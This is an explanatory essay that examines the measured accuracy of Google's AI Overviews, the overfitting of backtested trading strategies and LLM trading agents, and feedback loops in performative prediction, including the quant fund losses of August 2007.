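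A language model first turns the user's query into several related ones, a process Google calls query fan-out in its guide for website owners. For a query about fixing a lawn full of weeds, it might also search for the best herbicides and ways to prevent weeds. Google's ranking systems retrieve pages for these queries. The model then writes an answer from the pages and links to them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Filters determine whether users see the answer. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an overview should appear only when it adds something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in its quality.

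Errors can start with the query. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the system mishandled words such as "ignore" in May 2026, and that in June a person who searched for "you mean a lot to me" got a reply that read like flirting. Errors can also start with retrieval, which can return jokes or text from another AI system, especially if few serious pages deal with the question.

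The model can also misread a good page. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, for which the model found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. The model can also combine true facts about different people into a false statement about one of them. Forrester (2026) calls this error entity conflation in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*.

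The filters can let any of these errors through, so the accuracy users see depends on the filters as well as the model. Suppose the model would answer 950 of 1,000 queries correctly and 50 wrongly. If the filters hold back 40 of the wrong answers and 150 of the right ones, users see 810 answers, of which 10 (1.2%) are wrong. The model's own error rate is still 5%, and users will see more of its errors if they start asking odd questions that the filters don't detect.

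### The trial and the first two weeks

Google opened the trial in May 2023 to people who signed up through a programme called Search Labs. By September it was reporting particularly positive feedback from users aged 18 to 24, in *How we're responsibly expanding access to generative AI in Search*. The launch announcement, *Generative AI in Search*, reported billions of uses in the trial and said that people with AI Overviews searched more and were more satisfied with their results. Hundreds of millions of people were to get access that week.

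Users soon shared screenshots of wrong answers, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google explained on 30 May, in a blog post titled *AI Overviews*, that most of the bad answers were to queries people rarely make. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious page discusses it. The overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Other bad answers came from sarcastic forum posts, and in a few cases the model had misread a page.

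Google also wrote that some people seemed to be typing nonsense to provoke errors, and that many of the screenshots were fake. Some screenshots showed dangerous answers about smoking while pregnant or leaving dogs in cars, but Google denied that overviews had ever given those answers.

In its defence, Google reported that overviews were "on par" with featured snippets for accuracy in its tests. Featured snippets are an older feature that displays key information from a web page. Google gave no accuracy rate for either. It had also found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. But those policies cover harmful or obscene content, so most wrong answers would not count as violations.

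Google made more than a dozen changes, including these:

- It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, so that they would not get an overview.
- It limited the use of satire and humour as sources.
- It limited the use of forum posts and other user-generated content that could offer misleading advice.
- It restricted overviews on queries where they had not proved helpful.
- It tightened the conditions for showing overviews on health queries. It already aimed to keep them off hard news.

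These changes steer overviews away from difficult queries and poor sources. They do not necessarily make the model any better at reading a page.

### How the trial differed from public use

The trial was large enough that, over billions of uses, even an error that occurred once in 10 million answers would have appeared hundreds of times. But its users were volunteers who had signed up for experiments that Google warned "may vary" in quality. They were probably more forgiving of errors than people who get an overview without asking for one.

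People who used the feature after launch also had different reasons for searching than trial users did. 9to5Google (2023) reported Google's finding that trial users typed longer, more conversational questions and tried new kinds of query. Presumably most trial users wanted an answer. After the launch, anyone who found an absurd answer could share it with a large audience, which gave others a reason to look for more. The question about rocks became popular only because an overview had handled it badly, so the failure itself caused a distribution shift.

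The satisfaction results were unlikely to reveal the errors, because a user who believes a wrong answer may be satisfied with it. Google reported higher satisfaction at the launch, in the post that explained the errors, and, when it expanded to more countries, in *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*. If the errors affected satisfaction, the effect was too small to change Google's conclusion.

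The trial did produce one useful warning. In September 2023, Google wrote that a query with a false premise could lead to an answer that seemed to confirm the premise, even if the web pages were reliable. "How many rocks should I eat?" is such a query, because it assumes that people should eat rocks. Google was already updating the model to detect these queries, eight months before the launch. 9to5Google (2024) noticed that overviews appeared less often after the launch than in the trial, which suggests that Google had also made the public version more cautious.

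### Accuracy and sourcing in 2025 and 2026

Oumi, which makes tools for building AI models, ran the most widely reported independent test, working for the *New York Times*. It used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with known answers, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google replaced its Gemini 2 model with Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. However, the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers in February, up from 37% in October. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to 40%.

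A Google spokesperson told the *Times* that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. The second objection is fair, since OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so overviews probably make fewer errors on ordinary searches. The errors in SimpleQA matter less, because Oumi points out that Gemini models' scores change by no more than about three percentage points on a fact-checked subset that Google prefers.

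Oumi's test was also lenient in checking only the answer to the question, not the other facts in the overview. One overview correctly gave the age at which Dick Drago, a former baseball player, died but got the date wrong.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. A language model compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages and classified 11.0% as unsupported. The pages did not contain 7.0% of the claims, and for another 4.1%, a page contradicted the claim or the pages disagreed with one another. The researchers could not collect social media posts, so the true share of unsupported claims could be as low as 5.3%.

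The most recent study, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), ran 3,611 health questions in September 2026 from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with marking criteria written by physicians. In one question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview's instruction to keep the child awake was in none of the cited pages.

| | Oumi, February 2026 | Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 |
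|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Hard factual questions | Trending searches | Health questions |
| Share with an overview | Not reported | 13.7% | 96.4% |
| Claims that the cited sources support | 67% | 89% | 57% |
| Accuracy | 91% of answers correct | Not measured | 54% of available points |

The studies disagree most on health. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of the claims in health overviews, although they had only 74 such overviews. Agnoli and colleagues used a version of Oumi's checking software that was stricter than human checkers. After correcting for this, they estimated that 57% of claims were supported, with a 95% interval from 45% to 69%. Their questions averaged 44 words, while Xu and colleagues' searches were mostly a few words long. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that the overviews linked to, which probably makes its support figure too low. There is therefore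 no single accuracy rate for AI Overviews.

Unsupported statements can still be true, and Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews with better-supported statements did no better on the physicians' criteria. Most of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for missing content, and they recommended care with the right urgency in 95% of emergencies. But for 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had listed specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions made at least one. A language model graded the overviews, though it agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another.

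Omissions were also common in an earlier audit of 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025). According to Agnoli and colleagues, the vast majority of those overviews left out basic medical safeguards. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* found that answers can also change when the same question is repeated, so one correct answer does not guarantee that the next person will get it too.

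### What a small error rate means at Google's volume

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) combined the yearly total with Oumi's 9% error rate to estimate 225 billion wrong overviews a year. That figure is correct only if half of all searches show an overview. The table gives the number of wrong answers per day under other assumptions.

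| Share of searches with an overview | 9% wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2 billion | 137 million | 14 million |
| Half | 616 million | 68 million | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 169 million | 19 million | 1.9 million |

The 9% figure comes from unusually hard questions, and the 13.7% figure from trending searches, half of which were about sport. Neither is a good estimate for all searches, but the total number of wrong answers is very probably in the tens or hundreds of millions a day. If it were 169 million, the 2.5 billion people who use overviews each month would each get about one wrong answer every two weeks on average. Some of them would have found a wrong answer on an ordinary web page instead, and The Decoder notes that Oumi's study did not compare overviews with traditional search results.

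Even very rare errors can harm the people they concern. A German court held Google liable for false answers in its AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Forrester reported that by October 2026 two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech.

### Whether the 2024 errors predicted later performance

Screenshots of absurd answers are very weak evidence of how often AI Overviews are wrong. Even if overviews appeared on only 13.7% of searches and just one in 100 million were absurd, today's search volume would produce about 19 absurd overviews a day. Somebody who judged AI Overviews by the answers about rocks and glue would probably not have expected them to answer 91% of hard factual questions correctly less than two years later.

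Nobody published an error rate for May 2024, so it is unclear how much of that difference is improvement. The restrictions probably helped. Xu and colleagues found that social media and forums supplied 14% of the sources in overviews, compared with 50% of the links on the first page of results. The change of model also helped, at least with accuracy.

The 2024 errors were a better guide to the kinds of query the system handles badly, since Mehta's examples show that it still misread unusual phrases two years later. But the 2024 errors gave little indication of the ones that now seem most serious. Most people can tell that they should not eat rocks, but a patient may have no way of noticing that an overview has left out an important warning.

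## Trading strategies chosen for their past returns

An investment firm can test thousands of trading strategies on past prices in an afternoon and put money only into the best one. That strategy's past returns then depend on how many strategies the firm tested as well as on how good it is. Similarly, Google's flu search terms fit the past data partly because they were chosen from 50 million candidates.

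### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. A simple strategy might be to hold a share whenever its average price over the last *m* days is above its average over the last *n* days, with *m* smaller than *n*. The backtest applies this rule to past prices day by day and adds up the profits and losses. If *m* and *n* can be any whole numbers from 1 to 50, there are 1,225 versions of this strategy to try.

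Researchers usually compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio. This is the average return in excess of a risk-free asset, such as US Treasury bills, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. If the average is μ, the standard deviation is σ and there are *q* returns a year, the annual ratio is

SR = (μ/σ)√q.

A strategy that beats Treasury bills by an average of 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

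### The best of a thousand strategies without skill

Suppose a firm tests 1,000 strategies on one year of data, and none has any skill, so every true Sharpe ratio is zero. If the year contains *q* returns with standard deviation σ, a strategy's average return has a standard error of σ/√q. The annualised Sharpe ratio is that average divided by σ and multiplied by √q, so the 1,000 measured ratios scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.

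If the strategies are independent, the chance that all 1,000 ratios stay below *x* is Φ(x)^1000, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. This is one half when *x* is 3.2, so the highest Sharpe ratio has an even chance of exceeding 3.2. Its expected value is 3.24.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for any large number of strategies *N*:

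E[best] ≈ (1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)).

Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and *e* is about 2.718. For 1,000 strategies the formula gives 3.26, very close to the exact value. With *y* years of data, the effect of luck shrinks by a factor of √y.

| Strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
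| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.17 |

Trying ten strategies inflates the best past result nearly half as much as trying a thousand, so even the best of a dozen is likely to look better than it is. Bailey and colleagues calculate that if a researcher tries 45 independent strategies on five years of data, the best can be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if all of them are worthless.

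For comparison, *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) suggests that true annual Sharpe ratios are unlikely to be much above 2.5. After one year, the luckiest of 1,000 worthless strategies will therefore usually look better than almost any genuinely profitable one.

The figures in the table are for independent strategies, but real strategies overlap. The 1,225 moving-average rules would often hold the same share on the same days, so luck would raise the best past return among them only as much as it would among a much smaller number of unrelated rules.

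### Regression to the mean

Some strategies in real collections probably reflect skill. Suppose true annual Sharpe ratios average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Luck over one year adds variation with a standard deviation of 1, so the variance of the measured ratios is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and differences in skill account for a fifth of it. On average, a strategy's true ratio is therefore a fifth of its measured ratio. The best performer of 1,000 strategies would have a measured ratio of about 3.6 and a true ratio of about 0.7.

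This fall is regression to the mean, and it happens even if nothing in the market changes. Choosing the best past performer is still useful, since a true ratio of 0.7 is much better than the average of zero. With five years of data, the best strategy would have a lower measured ratio of 2.2, but its true ratio would be higher, at about 1.2.

One safeguard is to choose a strategy using part of the data and test it on the rest. This works if the researcher tests one strategy once. But if a firm keeps the best 50 of 1,000 worthless strategies and tests them all on a second year, about eight will show a Sharpe ratio above 1 again. Researchers also know roughly what markets did in the years used for testing, and may design strategies to suit them.

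### The probability of backtest overfitting

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues proposed checking the whole selection process instead of one strategy. It works as follows:

1. Put the returns of every strategy tried into a table, with one column per strategy and one row per day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Choose half of the blocks for training, and find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio on them.
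4. Rank that strategy against the others on the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat this for every possible choice of blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the training winner ranks below the median on the other half. For strategies without skill, it would average about 50%, because winning on one half would not predict performance on the other. In one of the team's examples, it was 74%. The winners had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 in training, and about 78% of them lost money on the other half. For a real investment strategy, the probability of overfitting was 4%.

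The method requires the results of every strategy tried, so a researcher can make its result misleading by hiding the failures. It also compares strategies only with one another, so the winner can stay above the median even when they all lose money. Because every block comes from the same history, a low figure does not show that the strategy will still work if the market later changes.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

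Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, instead raised the bar that a single strategy has to clear. Their measure is

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4) ).

*SR* is the Sharpe ratio per period, such as a day, and *T* is the number of periods. *SR*₀ is the expected highest ratio among *N* strategies without skill, calculated by multiplying the earlier formula by the standard deviation of the ratios across trials. The skewness γ₃ and kurtosis γ₄ allow for returns that are not normally distributed. A strategy that makes small steady gains and occasionally suffers a large loss gets a lower score because its Sharpe ratio is less certain.

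If a firm tried 1,000 strategies on a year of data, a winner with a ratio of 3.24 would score only about 50%, and it would need a ratio of about 4.9 to score 95%. That is a strict threshold, since the best of 1,000 would exceed 3.9 by luck alone only one time in 20.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) evaluated its main strategies after 545 logged trials, using 139 days of test data. Given those numbers, one strategy had to beat a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year. None of the paper's strategies came close.

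*N*, the number of versions the researchers tried, is hard to establish because published backtests rarely disclose it. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, still lists ignoring multiple tests among five common errors. Automated research can help with the count. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose strategies and a single program logs every candidate, so nobody can leave out the failures. But the log doesn't include trials that other people ran on the same market history, and the models may have read about the successful ones.

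### How strategies performed after the backtest

In *All that glitters is not gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues compared backtests of 888 strategies, written by users of the online trading-algorithm platform Quantopian, with the strategies' performance on at least six months of later market data. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Strategies that users had backtested more often tended to fall further short of their backtest results, as expected if users were selecting strategies for those results.

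The 2.5% partly reflects the short follow-up. Six months of data give an annual Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 1, they would explain only a third of the variation in ratios measured over six months. Other features of the backtests were better predictors. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak had some predictive value, and a machine-learning model combining many features explained 17% of the variation among strategies not used to train it.

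Professional products show a similar drop. Alpha Architect (2018) summarises a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks developed and promoted. The strategies' performance fell by a median of 73% between the backtest and live use. Selection probably explains much of the drop, but markets also changed between the two periods.

### Luck and competition among published predictors

A strategy can also stop working because other investors learn about it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated this effect from luck using 97 company characteristics that academic papers had linked to later share returns. For each characteristic, they measured returns during the period the original paper studied, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

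Returns were 26% lower between the end of a study's sample and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. A predictor that originally earned 10% a year would therefore have earned 7.4% and then 4.2%. Few investors could have read the papers before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published results.

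Some of their further evidence supports this. The remaining returns were higher among shares that are costly or risky to trade, where informed investors would find it hardest to compete the profit away. Returns also fell most for the predictors with the highest original returns, but regression to the mean would produce that pattern too. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that each later year of publication adds about five percentage points to the decay in a predictor's Sharpe ratio, which could likewise reflect either faster competition or more data mining.

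Researchers disagree about how many predictors were real in the first place. *Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020) rebuilt 452 of them in a way that reduced the influence of very small companies, and 65% failed the usual test of statistical significance. *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) followed the original methods more closely and found that, of 161 predictors that had been clearly significant in the original papers, 98% were significant again.

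That result mainly rules out mistakes in the original calculations rather than luck, because a lucky pattern will reappear whenever somebody analyses the same data in the same way. *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) provides better evidence against luck, as it finds that most predictors also work in new data from 93 countries.

Overall, published predictors have kept about 53% of their original returns. Predictors found by mechanically searching accounting data, without theory, have kept 51%. Academic reasoning therefore seems to do little to prevent decay, but even a mechanical search can find patterns that partly last.

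### Language-model traders over longer periods

Since 2023, researchers have built many trading agents around language models. Typically, the model receives recent prices, news and company filings and decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold. Most of the evidence for these agents comes from short backtests. *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading* (2024) surveyed 14 papers with real market data and found a median test period of 1.3 years. According to *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), most newer agents have also been tested over short periods, without controls for bias.

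Li, Kim and colleagues retested two of the best-known agents, FinMem and FinAgent, in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025). The agents' developers had tested each for only six months, FinMem on five shares and FinAgent on five shares and one cryptocurrency. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023, when the shares fell 20%. Over the same dates, the new team's version gained 20% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 5% with the larger GPT-4o. The original papers omitted details such as trading costs, which may explain part of the gap.

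The team then extended the test to cover 2004 to 2024. They also used simple rules to pick the shares from historical lists of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock market. The table compares the strategies' Sharpe ratios with those from buying and holding the same shares.

| Shares | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Netflix | 0.62 | 0.29 | −0.51 |
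| Random picks (91 companies) | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Recent winners (84 companies) | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The agents did best on Tesla, one of the shares their developers had chosen, but they did clearly worse than buy and hold on the broader groups of shares. FinAgent had the highest average return on recent winners, at 14% a year, but its results varied so much that the part of its return not explained by the market was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

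Li, Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious when markets rise and too aggressive when they fall. The first claim is well supported, but the second has little support, because only years in which the S&P 500 fell by at least 20% counted as falling markets, and 2008 was the only one. The agents also ran on models that are now well behind the best. The retest is therefore strong evidence that the early records overstated the agents' performance, but much weaker evidence about what an agent could do today.

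### When the model already knows the test period

Backtesting a strategy that uses a language model raises a problem that older strategies did not have. If the model was trained on text up to late 2023, that text included reports of which shares rose in 2022, so a backtest on 2022 partly tests what the model memorised. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4o reproduced S&P 500 closing prices to within 1% for dates in its training period but made far larger errors for later dates.

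*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the performance of five trading agents before and after October 2023, when the training data for their model, GPT-4o, ended. It used six months of 2021 and the second half of 2024 because the market rose by nearly the same amount in both, 13.8% and 13.4%. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period. The paper describes returns that collapse to "a statistical zero", but on these figures about half of the performance remained.

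The comparison covers only six months, and its five agents used the same model to trade the same group of shares, so they are far from five independent tests. In another experiment, the researchers altered the news, prices and other inputs, and FinMem still made the same prediction 82% of the time. Memory could explain this, but an agent that nearly always recommends holding would produce the same result.

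In their cleanest test, they added the leak on purpose by training two small models on market data from 2020 to 2022 and then testing them on part of the same period. One model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72%, and the other's from 55% to 77%. On data the models had not seen, their accuracy fell by about a fifth.

Leakage does not always improve a model's test results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that the size of the bias depends on the task, and that in a test with anonymised headlines, a model's general knowledge of a company distracted it more than knowledge of the future helped. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) lists possible remedies, including training models only on text from before each test date and suppressing memorised outcomes. It also notes that few papers on financial language models discuss such biases.

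### Live contests

Live trading removes the leak, because nobody knows tomorrow's prices. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 language models for 50 days and found that high scores on ordinary AI benchmarks did not lead to better trading. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest that began on 19 November 2025, in which each agent had $10,000 of simulated money and traded US shares and funds every hour. Models that could explain financial concepts well often struggled to trade on them. *When Agents Trade* (2025) introduced another contest, which had been running for two months when its organisers reported on it.

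These records are too short to identify a skilled trader. Over 50 trading days, an annualised Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2.2. Among 21 independent traders with no skill, the best would have an expected ratio of about 4.2 through luck alone. Agents that hold many of the same shares are not independent. This lowers the expected best ratio, but it also means that one good month for technology shares can make several agents look skilled.

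A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about 2.7 years for its expected result to reach the level that an unskilled trader would exceed only 5% of the time. AI companies usually replace their models well before then, so by the time a trading agent has a convincing live record, its owner will probably want to run it on a different model.

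## Feedback and many systems acting alike

In one of the live trading contests, each agent had only $10,000 of simulated money, so its orders could not move the prices at which it traded. A fund that invests a billion real dollars moves prices, usually to its own disadvantage. Other funds' programs may also be selling the same shares on the same day. A trial of one small copy of a system reveals little about either problem.

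### Predictions that change the outcome

When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service forecasts an empty road, drivers choose that road and make it busier. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses these examples to explain how a prediction can make itself true or false. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself.

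Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, worked out what this means for machine learning. Developers normally choose a model's parameters, θ, to minimise its average loss ℓ(z; θ), a measure of error, on examples *z* from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use and wrote it as D(θ). The model's performative risk is its average loss once people act on its predictions:

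PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model with parameters θ* is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that θ* itself produces:

E[ℓ(z; θ*)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ)] for every θ, where z comes from D(θ*).

A model is stable if retraining it on the latest data produces the same model. Operators can check this fairly easily because they need only current data. Checking whether a model is optimal is harder, because that depends on how people would respond to models that nobody has used yet. A test on past data does not establish either property, because the data comes from before the model was in use.

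### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk of default, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default. Suppose 4% of a group would default at the standard interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual default rate. The bank retrains its model after each round of loans.

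A traffic service might have the opposite problem. Suppose the actual delay on a road, in minutes, is 50 minus 1.5 times the forecast delay, because drivers avoid the road when the forecast delay is long. The service retrains after each round, and its next forecast equals the last actual delay.

| Round | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Forecast delay (minutes) | Actual delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
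| 1 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 6.0% | 7.0% | 17.0 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 7.0% | 7.5% | 24.5 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 7.8% | 13.3 | 30.1 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 7.9% | 30.1 | 4.8 |

The bank's first model fits the past data perfectly but misses a third of the defaults once it is in use. Retraining then brings its prediction closer and closer to 8%, where it is right. A traffic forecast of 20 minutes would also be right, but the first forecast is two minutes too high, and each retraining increases the error by 50%.

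Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Both examples use squared error, for which β and γ are equal, so the factor is ε, which is 0.5 for the loans and 1.5 for the road.

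If the response to predictions can change abruptly, there may be no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues describe a prediction between 0 and 1 whose outcome is 0 when the prediction is above one half and 1 when it is below. The prediction could be the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge that everybody avoids if a jam seems likely. A service that retrains each day on the latest day's data will alternate between predicting 1 and 0, and will be wrong every day.

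Part of the trouble is that the service uses only the last day's data. If it averaged all the days so far, starting from a forecast of 0, it would predict 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and settle near one half. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved a general version of this. If an operator's learning method does nearly as well over time as the best single model in hindsight, then choosing at random among the resulting models is close to stable, however people respond. That rules out a runaway loop but doesn't make the forecast useful. Drivers would learn nothing from a forecast of about 50%, and the bridge would still have a jam every other day.

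A stable model can also be a bad one. At the bank's stable point, 8% of borrowers default, twice as many as at the standard rate, and the bank's data contain no evidence against the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. If the bank predicted no defaults and charged everybody the standard rate, its prediction would be wrong, but only 4% would default. Even its average squared error would be lower, at 0.040 instead of 0.074, because there would be fewer defaults to miss. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible however people respond, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

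### Clicks and AI-written pages in search

A search engine that ranks pages by their clicks can get stuck in the same way, because people click on the top result partly because it is at the top. Suppose 1,000 people run a search that returns two results. All of them look at the first, and 10% click on it. Only 300 look at the second, but 20% of those click. The first page gets 100 clicks and the second gets 60, so the worse page stays on top, and later searches will seem to confirm the ranking. If the engine swapped the two results for the next 1,000 searches, the better page would get 200 clicks and the other 30.

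The engine also gets no clicks on pages it doesn't display. Banks have a similar gap in their data, since they find out whether people repay only if they lend to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, found that retraining only on observed outcomes can mislead the process and remove the guarantee that it will settle.

AI-written answers can create another loop. If somebody publishes a wrong answer on a web page, a search engine may later retrieve that page as a source. Suppose each round of copying adds errors to 1% of statements. If nobody corrects them, about 10% will be wrong after ten rounds. If people correct half of the existing errors each round, the share settles at about 2%, so ground truth from outside the loop matters a great deal. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes a related danger in training, that models trained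 repeatedly on generated text can lose some of the variety in the original data or degenerate in other ways.

These arguments show that the loops are possible, but not how strong they are in a working search engine. Real cases are harder to measure because other things change at the same time. For example, Google's search suggestions probably increased the number of searches behind its flu estimates, but outsiders could not separate this effect from the effect of news coverage. The clearest case is the question about eating rocks, which almost nobody asked until screenshots of the answer spread.

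### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Trading programs can affect one another without retraining, by holding the same shares. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses within a few days. Press reports put their month-to-date losses at 5% to 30%.

The funds chose shares with quantitative models, and most were market-neutral. A market-neutral fund buys shares it expects to do well and sells short an equal value of shares it expects to do badly, meaning it borrows and sells them and must buy them back later. A general rise or fall in the market should therefore have little effect on its profits.

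Outsiders could not see the funds' trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. If share *i* returned *R*ᵢ yesterday and the average of *N* shares was *R*ₘ, its weight today was

wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ)/N.

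The strategy makes money when yesterday's price movements partly reverse. Its average return before trading costs fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006, as more money went into similar strategies. Funds could keep their returns up by borrowing. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund needed leverage of about 8:1 in 2006 to match the strategy's 1998 return with leverage of 2:1. Leverage of 8:1 means $8 of positions, counting both purchases and short sales, for each dollar of the fund's own capital.

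| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Test strategy | Test strategy at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6th | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7th | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8th | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9th | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10th | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations from zero, based on the strategy's daily variation in 2006. If returns were independent and normally distributed, a loss that large would practically never happen.

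Khandani and Lo think one or more large market-neutral funds had to close positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short. The other funds then cut their own positions to limit their risk, which moved prices further. Once the selling stopped, prices largely recovered.

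Leverage makes this loop much stronger. Suppose that whenever funds close 1% of their shared positions, prices move against them by 0.2%. At 8:1 leverage, an initial price move of 1% costs a fund 4% of its capital, so it has to close 4% of its positions to keep the same leverage. Prices then move by another 0.8%, which forces more closures, and the total move approaches 5%. At 2:1, the total would be only 1.25%. A fund that tested the strategy alone, with little money, would see none of this extra movement.

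By trying to be careful, the funds also missed part of the recovery. If we simply add up the daily returns, a fund that kept its leverage at 8:1 lost about 4% from Tuesday to Friday, while one that halved its leverage on Wednesday evening lost about 10%.

Past crises gave no warning of what happened in 2007. In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered huge losses, but the test strategy lost money on only three days that month. A stress test based on 1998 would therefore have made the strategy look safe. But by 2007, far more money was invested in similar strategies, and leverage was higher.

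### What is known about the forced sale

Share prices, trading volumes and the funds' reported losses were observed, and the simulated returns were calculated from the prices, but the forced sale is an inference. Khandani and Lo warn that their evidence is indirect and that they may be "far off the mark". They do not identify the fund that sold first.

The inference is still fairly strong. The losses began on days when the overall market rose, so ordinary selling of shares is an unlikely cause. They came shortly after the end of July, when funds were working out their losses on credit investments. The rapid recovery also suggests that the shares' underlying value had not changed much.

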